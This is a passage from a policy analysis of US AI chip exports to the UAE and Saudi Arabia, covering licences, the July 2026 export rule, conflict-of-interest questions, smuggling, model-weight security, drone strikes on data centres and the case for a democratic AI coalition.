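*U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) puts G42's total over the life of the deal at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it. That ratio seems to be based on G42 becoming a national validated end user, a status that would have let it install up to 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027. Reuters gave a similar ratio but compared G42's share with what the whole UAE could have had, which is misleading because the rule did not limit how many companies could get validated status there.

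The draft met resistance in Washington. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would break completely with China, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for "verifiable guardrails". Hawkins and colleagues also mention officials who questioned sending advanced AI to Gulf states with questionable human rights records, which is one of the few signs that anyone in government considered how the UAE is ruled.

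David Sacks, the White House adviser who led the talks, argued for the deal on commercial and strategic grounds. He wrote that China was catching up quickly and that the country that built its network of partners fastest would win. Nvidia and Oracle had made much the same argument against the Diffusion Rule. It was a stronger argument for selling the UAE some chips than for selling it half a million a year, because China had so few advanced chips to export.

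### The wait for licences

Chip exports still required licences after the May agreement, and these were slow to arrive. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reports that months after Trump's visit, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not issued any. Press reports that autumn suggested he was waiting for the UAE to make firmer plans for its American investments.

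In September 2025, Microsoft received the first licences of Trump's second term for chips in the UAE. They allowed it to ship GB300s with the combined computing power of 60,400 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. That is about 7,500 GB300s if Microsoft measured computing power by speed on 16-bit numbers. The licences covered nearly three times the computing power Microsoft had installed in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration.

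Microsoft planned to use the chips to run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others for customers in the UAE. It said it would spend $15.2 billion in the country between 2023 and 2029, including its stake in G42. This money went from the United States to the Gulf, while American officials usually emphasised money going the other way.

On 19 November 2025, while the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was visiting Washington, the Commerce Department approved sales to Gulf companies themselves. G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. A few hours earlier, Hancock reports, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so its licence covered less than 6 per cent of the planned purchase.

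G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's November *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The statement does not list the requirements, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the companies had to promise anything like the duty to prevent repression in the Diffusion Rule's public conditions.

The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as a regulatory precedent and a core part of Trump's "Compute Diplomacy". The sale showed that a state-backed Gulf company could own many of the best American chips instead of renting time on Microsoft's. But each licence covered far fewer chips than the 100,000 a year in the draft for G42.

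### How 35,000 chips compare with the old limits

The Diffusion Rule measured computing power in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A GB300 can perform about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 60,000. The calculation for each company's licence is:

35,000 chips × 60,000 TPP = 2.1 billion TPP

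Under the Diffusion Rule, all licensed buyers in a tier 2 country would have shared an ordinary allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. One company's licence in November 2025 covered about 2.7 times the computing power in the UAE's ordinary allocation.

The result depends on the number format used to rate the chip. Developers mostly use 4-bit numbers to run finished models and longer ones to train them. With 16-bit numbers, a GB300 performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 40,000, and the licence would equal 1.8 allocations. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that contains two of these processors. If the Commerce Department meant modules, all these figures double, but most coverage treated the 35,000 as single processors.

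The licences look less generous when compared with the limits for validated companies. The Diffusion Rule would have let one national validated end user install 1.58 billion TPP in the UAE by the end of 2025, somewhat less than G42's licence, and 5.06 billion by 2027, well over twice the licence. So in November 2025 the Trump administration had given G42 about as much as the Biden administration might have, if G42 could have passed the vetting. The terms changed much more eight months later.

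### The UAE rule of July 2026

BIS published the rule on 10 July 2026, and it took effect that day. It contains no limit on the number of chips.

BIS removed the UAE from two of its restrictive country groups, D:3 for concerns about chemical and biological weapons and D:4 for missile technology. This affected much more than AI. For example, an American manufacturer can now show a drone at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi under a standing exception, and American citizens face fewer restrictions on helping with Emirati drone programmes.

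BIS then moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the most favoured list. The countries already in it are mostly European democracies and belong to at least three of the four international groups that coordinate controls on weapons technology, while the UAE belongs to none. Israel, Singapore and Taiwan are in the less favoured A:6.

Buyers anywhere in an A:5 country can normally use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers many military items, satellites and goods with both civilian and military uses. In the UAE, only buyers on a special list can use it.

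Under the enforcement policy BIS had followed since May 2025, leaving D:4 would have ended the chip licence requirement for every company in the UAE without a Chinese parent. BIS prevented this by naming the UAE separately in the rule. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that the requirement stayed the same as when the UAE was in D:4, except for approved buyers.

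| Approved buyers in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors, a distinction Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* calls important. The national oil company, for example, still needs a licence for AI chips. So does a private bank in Dubai, although a bank in Warsaw does not. The eight American companies include Amazon and Google, which both offer Anthropic's models to their cloud customers, but not Anthropic itself.

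Every final recipient and user of a shipment has to be on the list. If G42 ordered chips for a Dubai bank to install and run, the bank would be a user and the exporter would need a licence. G42 could probably sell the bank time on chips in its own data centre instead, because BIS has generally not treated computing power sold over a network as an export. BIS's separate restrictions on particular buyers and uses, such as weapons programmes, still apply after approval.

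Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Defense Department, which normally helps review chip licences. Some officials there had doubted G42's break with China. BIS says it will weigh national security, foreign policy and a company's record of complying with the rules, but does not mention human rights.

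The rule may even make it easier for the UAE to get some equipment for repression. Strategic Trade Authorization covers some goods that the United States restricts for "crime control", a category meant largely to keep police equipment away from governments that would abuse it. Emirati agencies can now receive some of these goods without a licence.

### Must G42 become an American company?

G42 and Core42 have the least secure place on the list. Their approval ends automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS announces otherwise. BIS says in the preamble that if the two firms "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status, so they could stay Emirati and still be approved.

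BIS does not define a US company. G42 could perhaps qualify as one by setting up a parent company in Delaware, which would take a few days but leave it under the influence of the Emirati state. Selling a majority stake to Americans would be a more substantial change, because G42's owners include Mubadala and the ruling family, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon.

The deadline gives Washington leverage over G42's ownership and behaviour. It may also encourage the firm to import as many chips as it can before April. The rule does not specify what happens to chips already in Abu Dhabi if the approval lapses.

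### The reasons BIS gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the upgrade mainly by citing the UAE's military relationship with the United States. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and BIS says the UAE "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, but does not describe that role. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also says the new status will help the Emirati armed forces support American interests in the region.

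The other stated reasons are trade, the UAE's own export controls and its investment in America. BIS described the UAE in the Federal Register as a source of foreign direct investment "valued at over $1 trillion". The White House had put the figure at $35 billion for 2023. Direct investment usually means stakes of at least 10 per cent in a business, so the larger figure probably includes smaller shareholdings, bonds or money the UAE has only promised.

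In July the UAE repeated its promise to match its data centres with investments in the United States. BIS did not make this a condition in the rule itself. If the UAE does not invest, BIS would have to amend the rule to withdraw the approvals for government agencies and American companies, but it could let G42's approval lapse.

None of the stated reasons concerns how the UAE is governed. BIS expected about 50 fewer licence applications a year and a saving of $950 in administrative costs, but these figures give little sense of how large the change is, because a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

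### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia and Qatar remain in group D:4. Their companies have to apply to BIS for AI chips, and it can refuse, delay or add conditions to each application. American companies also need licences for their data centres there, whereas eight of them can now import chips freely into the UAE. A company such as Microsoft or Google therefore has a reason to choose Abu Dhabi over Riyadh even if power and land cost the same.

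Humain has agreements with many of the same American suppliers as G42. Its latest programme with Nvidia would also mostly serve an American company, with 50 of the 84 megawatts intended for a customer that Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

Qatar has no equivalent of the Abu Dhabi agreement. In December 2025 it set up an AI company, Qai, which plans a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. Qai will have to get American chips through the ordinary licensing process.

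BIS has not explained why it upgraded only the UAE. Defence ties cannot be the whole reason, because Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the region. The UAE's formal status as a Major Defense Partner, its AI agreement, its promised investments and the war probably all helped. Political freedom did not decide it, since Qatar has the highest Freedom House score of the three states but has gained the least from its place in the coalition.

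### Promised, licensed, delivered and running

The announcements make Gulf computing power look much larger than it is. G42 and Humain have both received chips, but neither has published a full count of what it has installed.

| Stage | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | 500,000 chips a year in the reported draft | 600,000 chips over three years, some for sites in the United States |
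| Licensed | 35,000 GB300s for G42 and about 7,500 for Microsoft in 2025; no licence needed by approved buyers since July 2026 | 35,000 GB300s for Humain in November 2025 |
| Delivered | First batch under the new deals by May 2026, size undisclosed | First batch in December 2025, size undisclosed |
| Running | Microsoft's existing chips; no computing power yet at Stargate UAE in mid-November 2026 | At least one Humain cluster |

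Saudi Arabia got its first shipment sooner. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) reported that Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced it on 29 December 2025. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain to launch data centers with US chips* reported that the company had planned to open data centres in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, each with up to 100 megawatts. A Humain cluster now does work for the Saudi Ministry of Commerce. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* calls the cluster a small fraction of what the company has committed to build.

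The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced a first delivery of chips to the UAE in May 2026, a year after the agreement and two months before the July rule. "We are not hedging," he said in The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). The delivery was presumably the first under the new agreement, because Microsoft had been running Nvidia chips in the country for some time.

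The Abu Dhabi campus took longer. On 18 November Epoch AI still put the computing power of Stargate UAE at zero, though its latest satellite image was a year old. In early December G42's data centre company, Khazna, said it had finished two buildings with a capacity of 200 megawatts. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, they were only entering commissioning, in which engineers test the power, cooling and servers. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate. Epoch had noted that a data centre there was running more than a year late.

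Two hundred megawatts could power about 100,000 GB300s, according to an estimate from the research firm TrendForce in Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). G42's November licence would cover only about a third of that number. But Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that the licence gave G42 the chips it needed for the first phase, so other companies may be supplying the rest. Since July, G42 and its American partners have been able to order more without asking BIS.

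A full first phase would have a TPP of about 6 billion, more than seven times the Diffusion Rule's ordinary allocation for the whole country. Epoch expects the cluster to reach 1 gigawatt around January 2028, with newer chips and the computing power of about 2 million H100s, roughly forty times the allocation. That date assumes that construction speeds up, but Epoch reports no clear sign of more buildings in the image from November 2025.

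Smaller buyers add to the total. Aleria, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026), though its expansion includes a data centre in the United States. Aleria was not on the approved list in July, so it would need a licence for any chips it installs in the UAE.

### MGX and the Trump family's cryptocurrency company

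While the US government was deciding how many chips to give the UAE, Emirati investors were doing business with the president's family. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42, which wanted the chips, and MGX.

In March 2025 MGX agreed to invest $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. On 1 May, two weeks before the Abu Dhabi campus was unveiled, World Liberty Financial announced that MGX would pay in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin. The Trump family owned part of World Liberty, and its founders included relatives of Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the Middle East. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* lists the payment among the steps in an Emirati "charm offensive", along with the promise to invest $1.4 trillion in America.

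A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, in this case one dollar. The issuer invests buyers' dollars in safe assets such as short-term government debt and keeps the interest until someone cashes in the tokens. At 4 per cent interest, $2 billion earns $80 million a year before costs. World Liberty therefore stood to gain from MGX's choice of currency, even though the $2 billion was going to Binance.

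The Wall Street Journal reported a more direct link in January 2026. It found that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, four days before Trump's inauguration, to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million. About $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family companies. Neither side had disclosed the purchase.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat and long-standing critic of the chip deals, called this corruption. She said that the administration should reverse its decision to sell advanced chips to the UAE and that Witkoff, Sacks and Lutnick should testify to Congress. The White House replied that Trump acted only in the interests of the American public, that his children managed his assets in a trust, and that there were no conflicts of interest. Trump said that his family handled the business and that he had not known about the investment. World Liberty said that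 neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in the deal.

The money created a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, because the president's family could profit from good relations with a man who wanted something from the US government. A trust run by the president's children does not remove that interest. It is much less clear whether the money changed any decision. The New York Times investigated the chip and cryptocurrency deals in September 2025 and found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other.

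Some evidence also counts against a trade. Humain and G42 got licences for the same number of chips on the same day, even though no comparable Saudi stake in World Liberty has come to light. The administration had wider commercial reasons to sell chips to the Gulf, and it loosened controls for other countries too. In July 2026 it could also cite the UAE's part in the war as a reason.

It is harder to explain in this way why the July rule states that BIS "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers in the UAE. MGX is not on the approved list, and BIS makes no such promise to any other company in the rule and gives no reason for this one.

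## How secure are chips and AI models placed in the Gulf?

The best-documented cases of chip smuggling to China run through Southeast Asia, and none includes an identified route through the Gulf. War has done more visible harm to the Gulf's data centres. Iranian drones knocked Amazon facilities in the UAE and Bahrain offline in March 2026, and services there were still disrupted ten days later. A Chinese company could also rent chips through a front company, and a spy or dishonest employee could copy the weights of a leading model, but these dangers are harder to judge because they leave little trace.

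### Smuggled chips

A smuggler usually finds or sets up a company that looks like a legitimate buyer, orders servers in its name and ships them to China through a third country. In a Florida case, the buyer was Janford Realtor, which had never done any real-estate business. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reports that the firm's chips allegedly travelled through Malaysia and Thailand. In a Houston case, prosecutors say a warehouse replaced the Nvidia markings on the goods with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN.

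Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100s. It discounted that total for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of diversion. A second estimate, based on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sells, was somewhat higher. The combined range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

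Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch's list. One is an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers through a front company in Southeast Asia, and the other involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) also describes Southeast Asian transit points. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from trade and company records, traced 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Customs figures also suggest diversion through Malaysia. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

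None of these cases involves the Gulf, as far as their published details show. But those details don't include a route for some of the smaller cases, and an unnamed source told Reuters in January 2025 that smugglers were also working from the UAE. Dubai is a large re-export port, and the US government has blacklisted many Emirati traders for supplying Russia and Iran.

The Gulf's clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Few advanced chips had reached the region by 2025, and buyers there had needed licences since 2023. Exporters could ship to Malaysia and Singapore without a licence, which made those countries easier routes for smugglers. Since November 2026, companies in both countries have needed licences too, but approved buyers in the UAE have not, so smugglers might now choose the UAE instead.

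The AI servers going to the Gulf are harder to smuggle than older ones. Nvidia's GB300 chips usually come in liquid-cooled racks of 72 that weigh well over a tonne and draw roughly 130 kilowatts, while older servers hold eight chips each, fit in a crate and run in an ordinary air-cooled room. G42's licence for 35,000 chips would fill about 490 of the new racks. An inspector could count that many in a day, and the company using them would notice when one stopped working. The draft US–UAE deal covers 500,000 chips a year. For a tenth of those to go missing, nearly 700 racks would have to disappear from the Emirati sites annually.

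Counting servers is not enough to detect smuggling, though. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the 2,107 servers the company's compliance team recorded in August 2025 were dummies, and that the real ones had already gone to China. They also have a recording from that December in which, they say, a Taiwanese broker and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. EconoTimes reports that the broker, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Supermicro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty.

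A better check compares what a company has imported with what it can show in operation. Nvidia did roughly this with Megaspeed and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, though the company had imported at least 136,000. The missing 50,000 may not all have gone to China, and Epoch says it is possible that none did. But Nvidia made the comparison only after the chips had left its possession. Location checks built into chips, which the Chip Security Act would require, could reveal diversion sooner.

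In the UAE, American companies will operate most of the new machines and can monitor them. Chips that go directly to Emirati government agencies are a bigger worry. These agencies include the armed forces, whose sites have restricted access, and they don't need a licence, so BIS can't require inspections as a licence condition. BIS says in the Federal Register that it has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, but the July rule sets no requirements for guarding or counting the chips.

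### Chips rented from a distance

A Chinese developer that cannot import a chip may still be able to use one abroad. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 carrying hard drives full of data. They planned to train models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the results home. This was not smuggling, because the chips stayed in Malaysia, and BIS did not yet restrict such rentals.

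The November 2026 rule closed most of this gap by requiring a licence for large rentals to Chinese companies, and it applies in the Gulf too. G42 and the American companies on the UAE's approved list must comply, because BIS placed the requirement in part 744 of its regulations and the July rule leaves that part in force for approved buyers. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also binds operators that had no part in the original sale of the chips.

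Rentals without a licence are limited to about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s (less than three racks). Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that the AI Diffusion Rule used as its threshold for an advanced model. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators. It could use those chips to run finished models or small experiments, but they would be poorly suited to training a large model.

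Enforcement depends on the operator finding out who its customers are. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. It therefore has to trace a customer's ownership up to the ultimate parent. For chip sales, Crowell & Moring already recommends analyzing who ultimately benefits from the buyer's business. Tracing ownership can be slow. C4ADS describes a web of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China, and Megaspeed was one of the most closely watched companies in the trade. A small start-up in Dubai with a local bank account and a few local employees would attract much less attention.

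A recent BIS rule on H200 chip sales to China explicitly requires buyers to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. The July rule for the UAE contains no similar requirement.

The strictest publicly known Gulf terms come from the 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42, which Washington sought because of G42's past links to China. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that G42 agreed to screen its customers and exclude Chinese ones, with a joint committee meant to review compliance every quarter. This exclusion is stricter than the November rule, which allows small rentals. But the agreement itself is secret, and it appears to cover only systems that Microsoft operates in G42's buildings.

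Chavez found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE, or for the Saudi projects that Humain announced with Amazon and Nvidia. He expected export licences to fill part of the gap. They would ban Chinese technology and personnel, and give Americans access to logs and the right to inspect. The Commerce Department has not published the conditions of the licences that G42 and Humain received a month later, and it is unclear whether any of those conditions apply to chips that G42 has bought without a licence since July 2026.

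### Stolen weights and pressure from the host

An American company running its model on machines in Abu Dhabi has to keep a copy of the weights there. Encryption protects the file in storage, but the chips have to decrypt it to use it. A thief might get the weights through a software flaw, a stolen administrator's password, physical access to a running machine or a cooperative employee. Copying a terabyte at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. Operators can slow this down by capping how fast data leaves the servers holding the weights. At one megabit per second, the same copy would take about three months.

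In a 2024 report, RAND researchers described 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand the most capable state agencies, and the researchers did not think any company could reach it yet. They advised developers to keep their weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems. Every additional data centre that holds a copy goes against that advice, whether it is in the United States or the Gulf.

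In the Gulf, the host government also has power over the data centre and the people in it. In the arrangement Chavez describes, Microsoft runs the cloud software, while G42 owns and operates the data centre. The people who control the doors, the electricity and the repairs therefore work for a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. The government could also send in the police. Nearly nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners who need a residence permit, so it could expel an engineer who refused to help it, or threaten to do so.

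Both the UAE and Saudi Arabia have obtained secrets through Americans or American companies. In 2021 three former members of the US intelligence community or military admitted to helping an Emirati company carry out hacking operations for the UAE's government. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent. He had passed on information about the kingdom's critics. Hosting a data centre would also give either state physical access, which is much harder to defend against.

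The UAE's motive for stealing a model is less obvious, because it can already use leading American models and a stolen one would be out of date within a year or so. If Washington traced the theft to the UAE, it could stop the supply of chips. China has more to gain, and its agents could try to recruit staff at a Gulf site without the host's help. The worst case may be that a Gulf government discovers such an operation and does not tell Washington, in order to protect its relations with Beijing.

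Companies can reduce the risk in some ways. According to Chavez, Microsoft considered a "vault-within-a-vault" design that would isolate the chips and weights from the rest of the data centre, both physically and in software. Recent Nvidia chips can also keep a model encrypted until it is inside the processor. This protects well against a dishonest technician but less reliably against a state that can take the hardware to a laboratory. The surest method is to keep the strongest models at home and let Gulf customers use them over the internet.

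Law offers weaker protection. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* discusses Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", which would let foreign governments and companies keep control of their data under their own national laws. These might stop a local court from ordering a company to hand over a file, but they would not stop a secret search. American export law also has no specific control on model weights, now that the Diffusion Rule's is gone.

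### The strikes of March 2026

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. Another strike landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The company said the attacks had caused structural damage and "disrupted power delivery to our infrastructure".

Fortune published the statement two days later in *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the drone strikes the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

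AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate sites that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. The strikes disabled two of the Emirati region's three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the usual backup plans, which assume that only one zone will fail. Customers were responsible for arranging their own backups in other regions.

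About 60 AWS services went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, including rented servers, file storage and databases that many other companies' products depend on. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride-sharing, food delivery and business software among the services that people in the region lost. AWS warned that it expected recovery "to be prolonged", Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. Its services in the affected regions were still disrupted on 11 March, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

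According to the same article, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the Bahrain site because the American military used it. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, but has not disclosed where, or whether the strikes affected its work. Iran also threatened other data centres in the region. This is a problem for the entente strategy, which would use a lead in AI to gain military superiority. If the coalition does military work in Gulf data centres, it gives its enemies a reason to bomb them, and an enemy may assume the coalition is doing such work even if it isn't.

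The strikes hit ordinary cloud facilities and did not test how well a large AI cluster would withstand an attack. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they could resume an interrupted run elsewhere if they had stored the copies abroad and could find enough free chips. Finding the chips would be hardest, since no company keeps 100,000 of them idle. The costs also favour the attacker, since an Iranian attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars and a single rack of GB300s costs several million. A hit on the cooling plant or a substation could stop hundreds of racks.

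CSIS had warned before the strikes that data centres might become targets, as oil facilities had been. It cited the 2019 drone attack that disrupted nearly half of Saudi oil production, and the cutting of four Red Sea cables in 2024, which affected about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Even if a war left a cluster in Abu Dhabi undamaged, it could be of little use to customers abroad if its cables failed.

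Investors have mostly stayed. EnterpriseAM, a regional business news service, reported that planned data centres worth $46.1 billion in the UAE and $35.3 billion in Saudi Arabia were still going ahead, with money from companies including Microsoft, AWS, OpenAI and xAI. It asked whether cheap power, state capital and friendly regulation would outweigh the new risks. Insurance is one cost that could change the answer. Standard commercial property policies exclude war damage, so owners must buy separate cover, bear the loss themselves or persuade the host government to bear it.

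### Who would have leverage over whom?

Supporters of the Gulf deals think American control of the technology will keep the host countries loyal. Nvidia releases better chips almost every year, and a host that loses access to them will fall behind even if it keeps the old ones. It also needs American software updates, spare parts and, at most of the planned sites, American operators. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) says the Gulf could become a third major centre of AI computing, after the United States and China. The paper argues that this centre would add to American capacity and help the United States outcompete China in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia, because it would be tied to American firms commercially and technically.

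Tim Fist, who co-wrote CNAS's estimate of chip smuggling, told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that sharing computing power on conditions could lead to a "chips-for-peace-style" system in which many countries accept common rules in return for access. The article added that success would depend on the conditions and how well they were enforced. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, describes data centres and chip access as tools of American power in the Gulf, but calls the leverage fragile and warns that badly enforced arrangements could become "conduits for adversaries".

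Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment reject the bargain in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025). They argue that the United States has only recently freed itself from dependence on the region's oil and should not now depend on it for AI. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, which favours the partnership, also says that Gulf governments see large-scale computing, together with energy, as a source of "new geo-economic leverage in the coming decades".

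How much leverage the Gulf states gain depends partly on their share of the world's computing power. TBPN Digest's *Are Gulf Data Centers a Geopolitical Risk?* (2026), a short reply to a Financial Times column, compares the 5 gigawatts planned in Abu Dhabi with 150 gigawatts of filed plans in the United States. Abu Dhabi's figure is about 3 per cent of the American one, far below Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking. But developers never build many of the projects they file, so the number of actual chips is a better measure.

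Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100s were about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total equivalent to some 22 million H100s. Epoch expects Stargate UAE to have the equivalent of 2 million H100s around January 2028. That would have been 9 per cent of the 2025 total, but it will be a little over 2 per cent of the world's total if that has quadrupled by then. The whole campus, if filled with similar chips by the same date, would have about 11 per cent. That would be enough to take the critics' worry seriously, but construction is far too slow to reach it by then.

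A small share of the world's computing power can be a large share of one company's. If OpenAI came to rely on Abu Dhabi for a tenth of its capacity, losing electricity there would hurt it badly. Even an unspoken threat to cut the supply would give OpenAI a strong reason to ask Washington to give the UAE what it wanted.

The comparison with oil is also partly reassuring for America. When Gulf governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s, they gained fields that would produce for decades. A government that seized an AI cluster would own machines that lose most of their value within about five years, and would probably get no replacements. But a few years may be all that matters to a coalition whose plan depends on a temporary lead.

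CSIS describes the relationship as "asymmetric interdependence", in which the United States relies on the Gulf to expand quickly and the Gulf relies on American technology. It notes that China remains a real alternative for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, because it sells less advanced chips but with fewer restrictions. It also expects AI to tie the United States to the region more closely than the US government admits in its official strategy.

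American leverage works only if Washington is willing to use it. Cutting off the UAE would cost Nvidia sales, strand the American companies operating in Abu Dhabi and anger a government that helped in the war with Iran. Winter-Levy told Hancock in November 2026 that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts, "probably with more attention to compliance and things like end-use checks". Washington will have more to lose by acting on the results of those checks as American companies build more in the Gulf.

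## Can a coalition that includes autocracies be justified as a democratic one?

A coalition that includes autocracies can be only partly justified as a democratic one. The case for a democratic lead in AI is compatible with selling some chips to Gulf monarchies, or taking their money on terms that give them no control. It is harder to reconcile with building some of the largest clusters in Abu Dhabi. It does not support letting the Emirati armed forces import AI chips without a licence, which American rules have allowed since July 2026.

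### The argument and its premises

Defenders of the coalition rarely set the argument out in full, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

- Whoever leads in advanced AI will gain great military, economic and political power.
- Autocratic rulers would abuse that power more than elected governments would.
- Democracies can gain the lead and keep it if they work together.
- Therefore democracies should form a coalition and hold the lead.

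In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei illustrates the power that AI confers by comparing a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI may remove the need. In *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy add that growing economies need skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and that strong armies can turn on the ruler. Advanced AI could loosen both constraints on rulers. They also think autocracies are more likely to cause a disastrous AI accident, because secrecy and fear of reporting bad news helped to produce disasters like Chernobyl.

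Critics question the premises of a democratic AI coalition, regardless of whether it includes the Gulf states. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, before a slightly better model gives it military domination. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own people, whereas other countries should worry about aggression. A repressive state can indeed be peaceful towards its neighbours, but this objection gives little weight to the people who live under its government, whom Amodei also wants to protect.

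### Where the Gulf monarchies strain it

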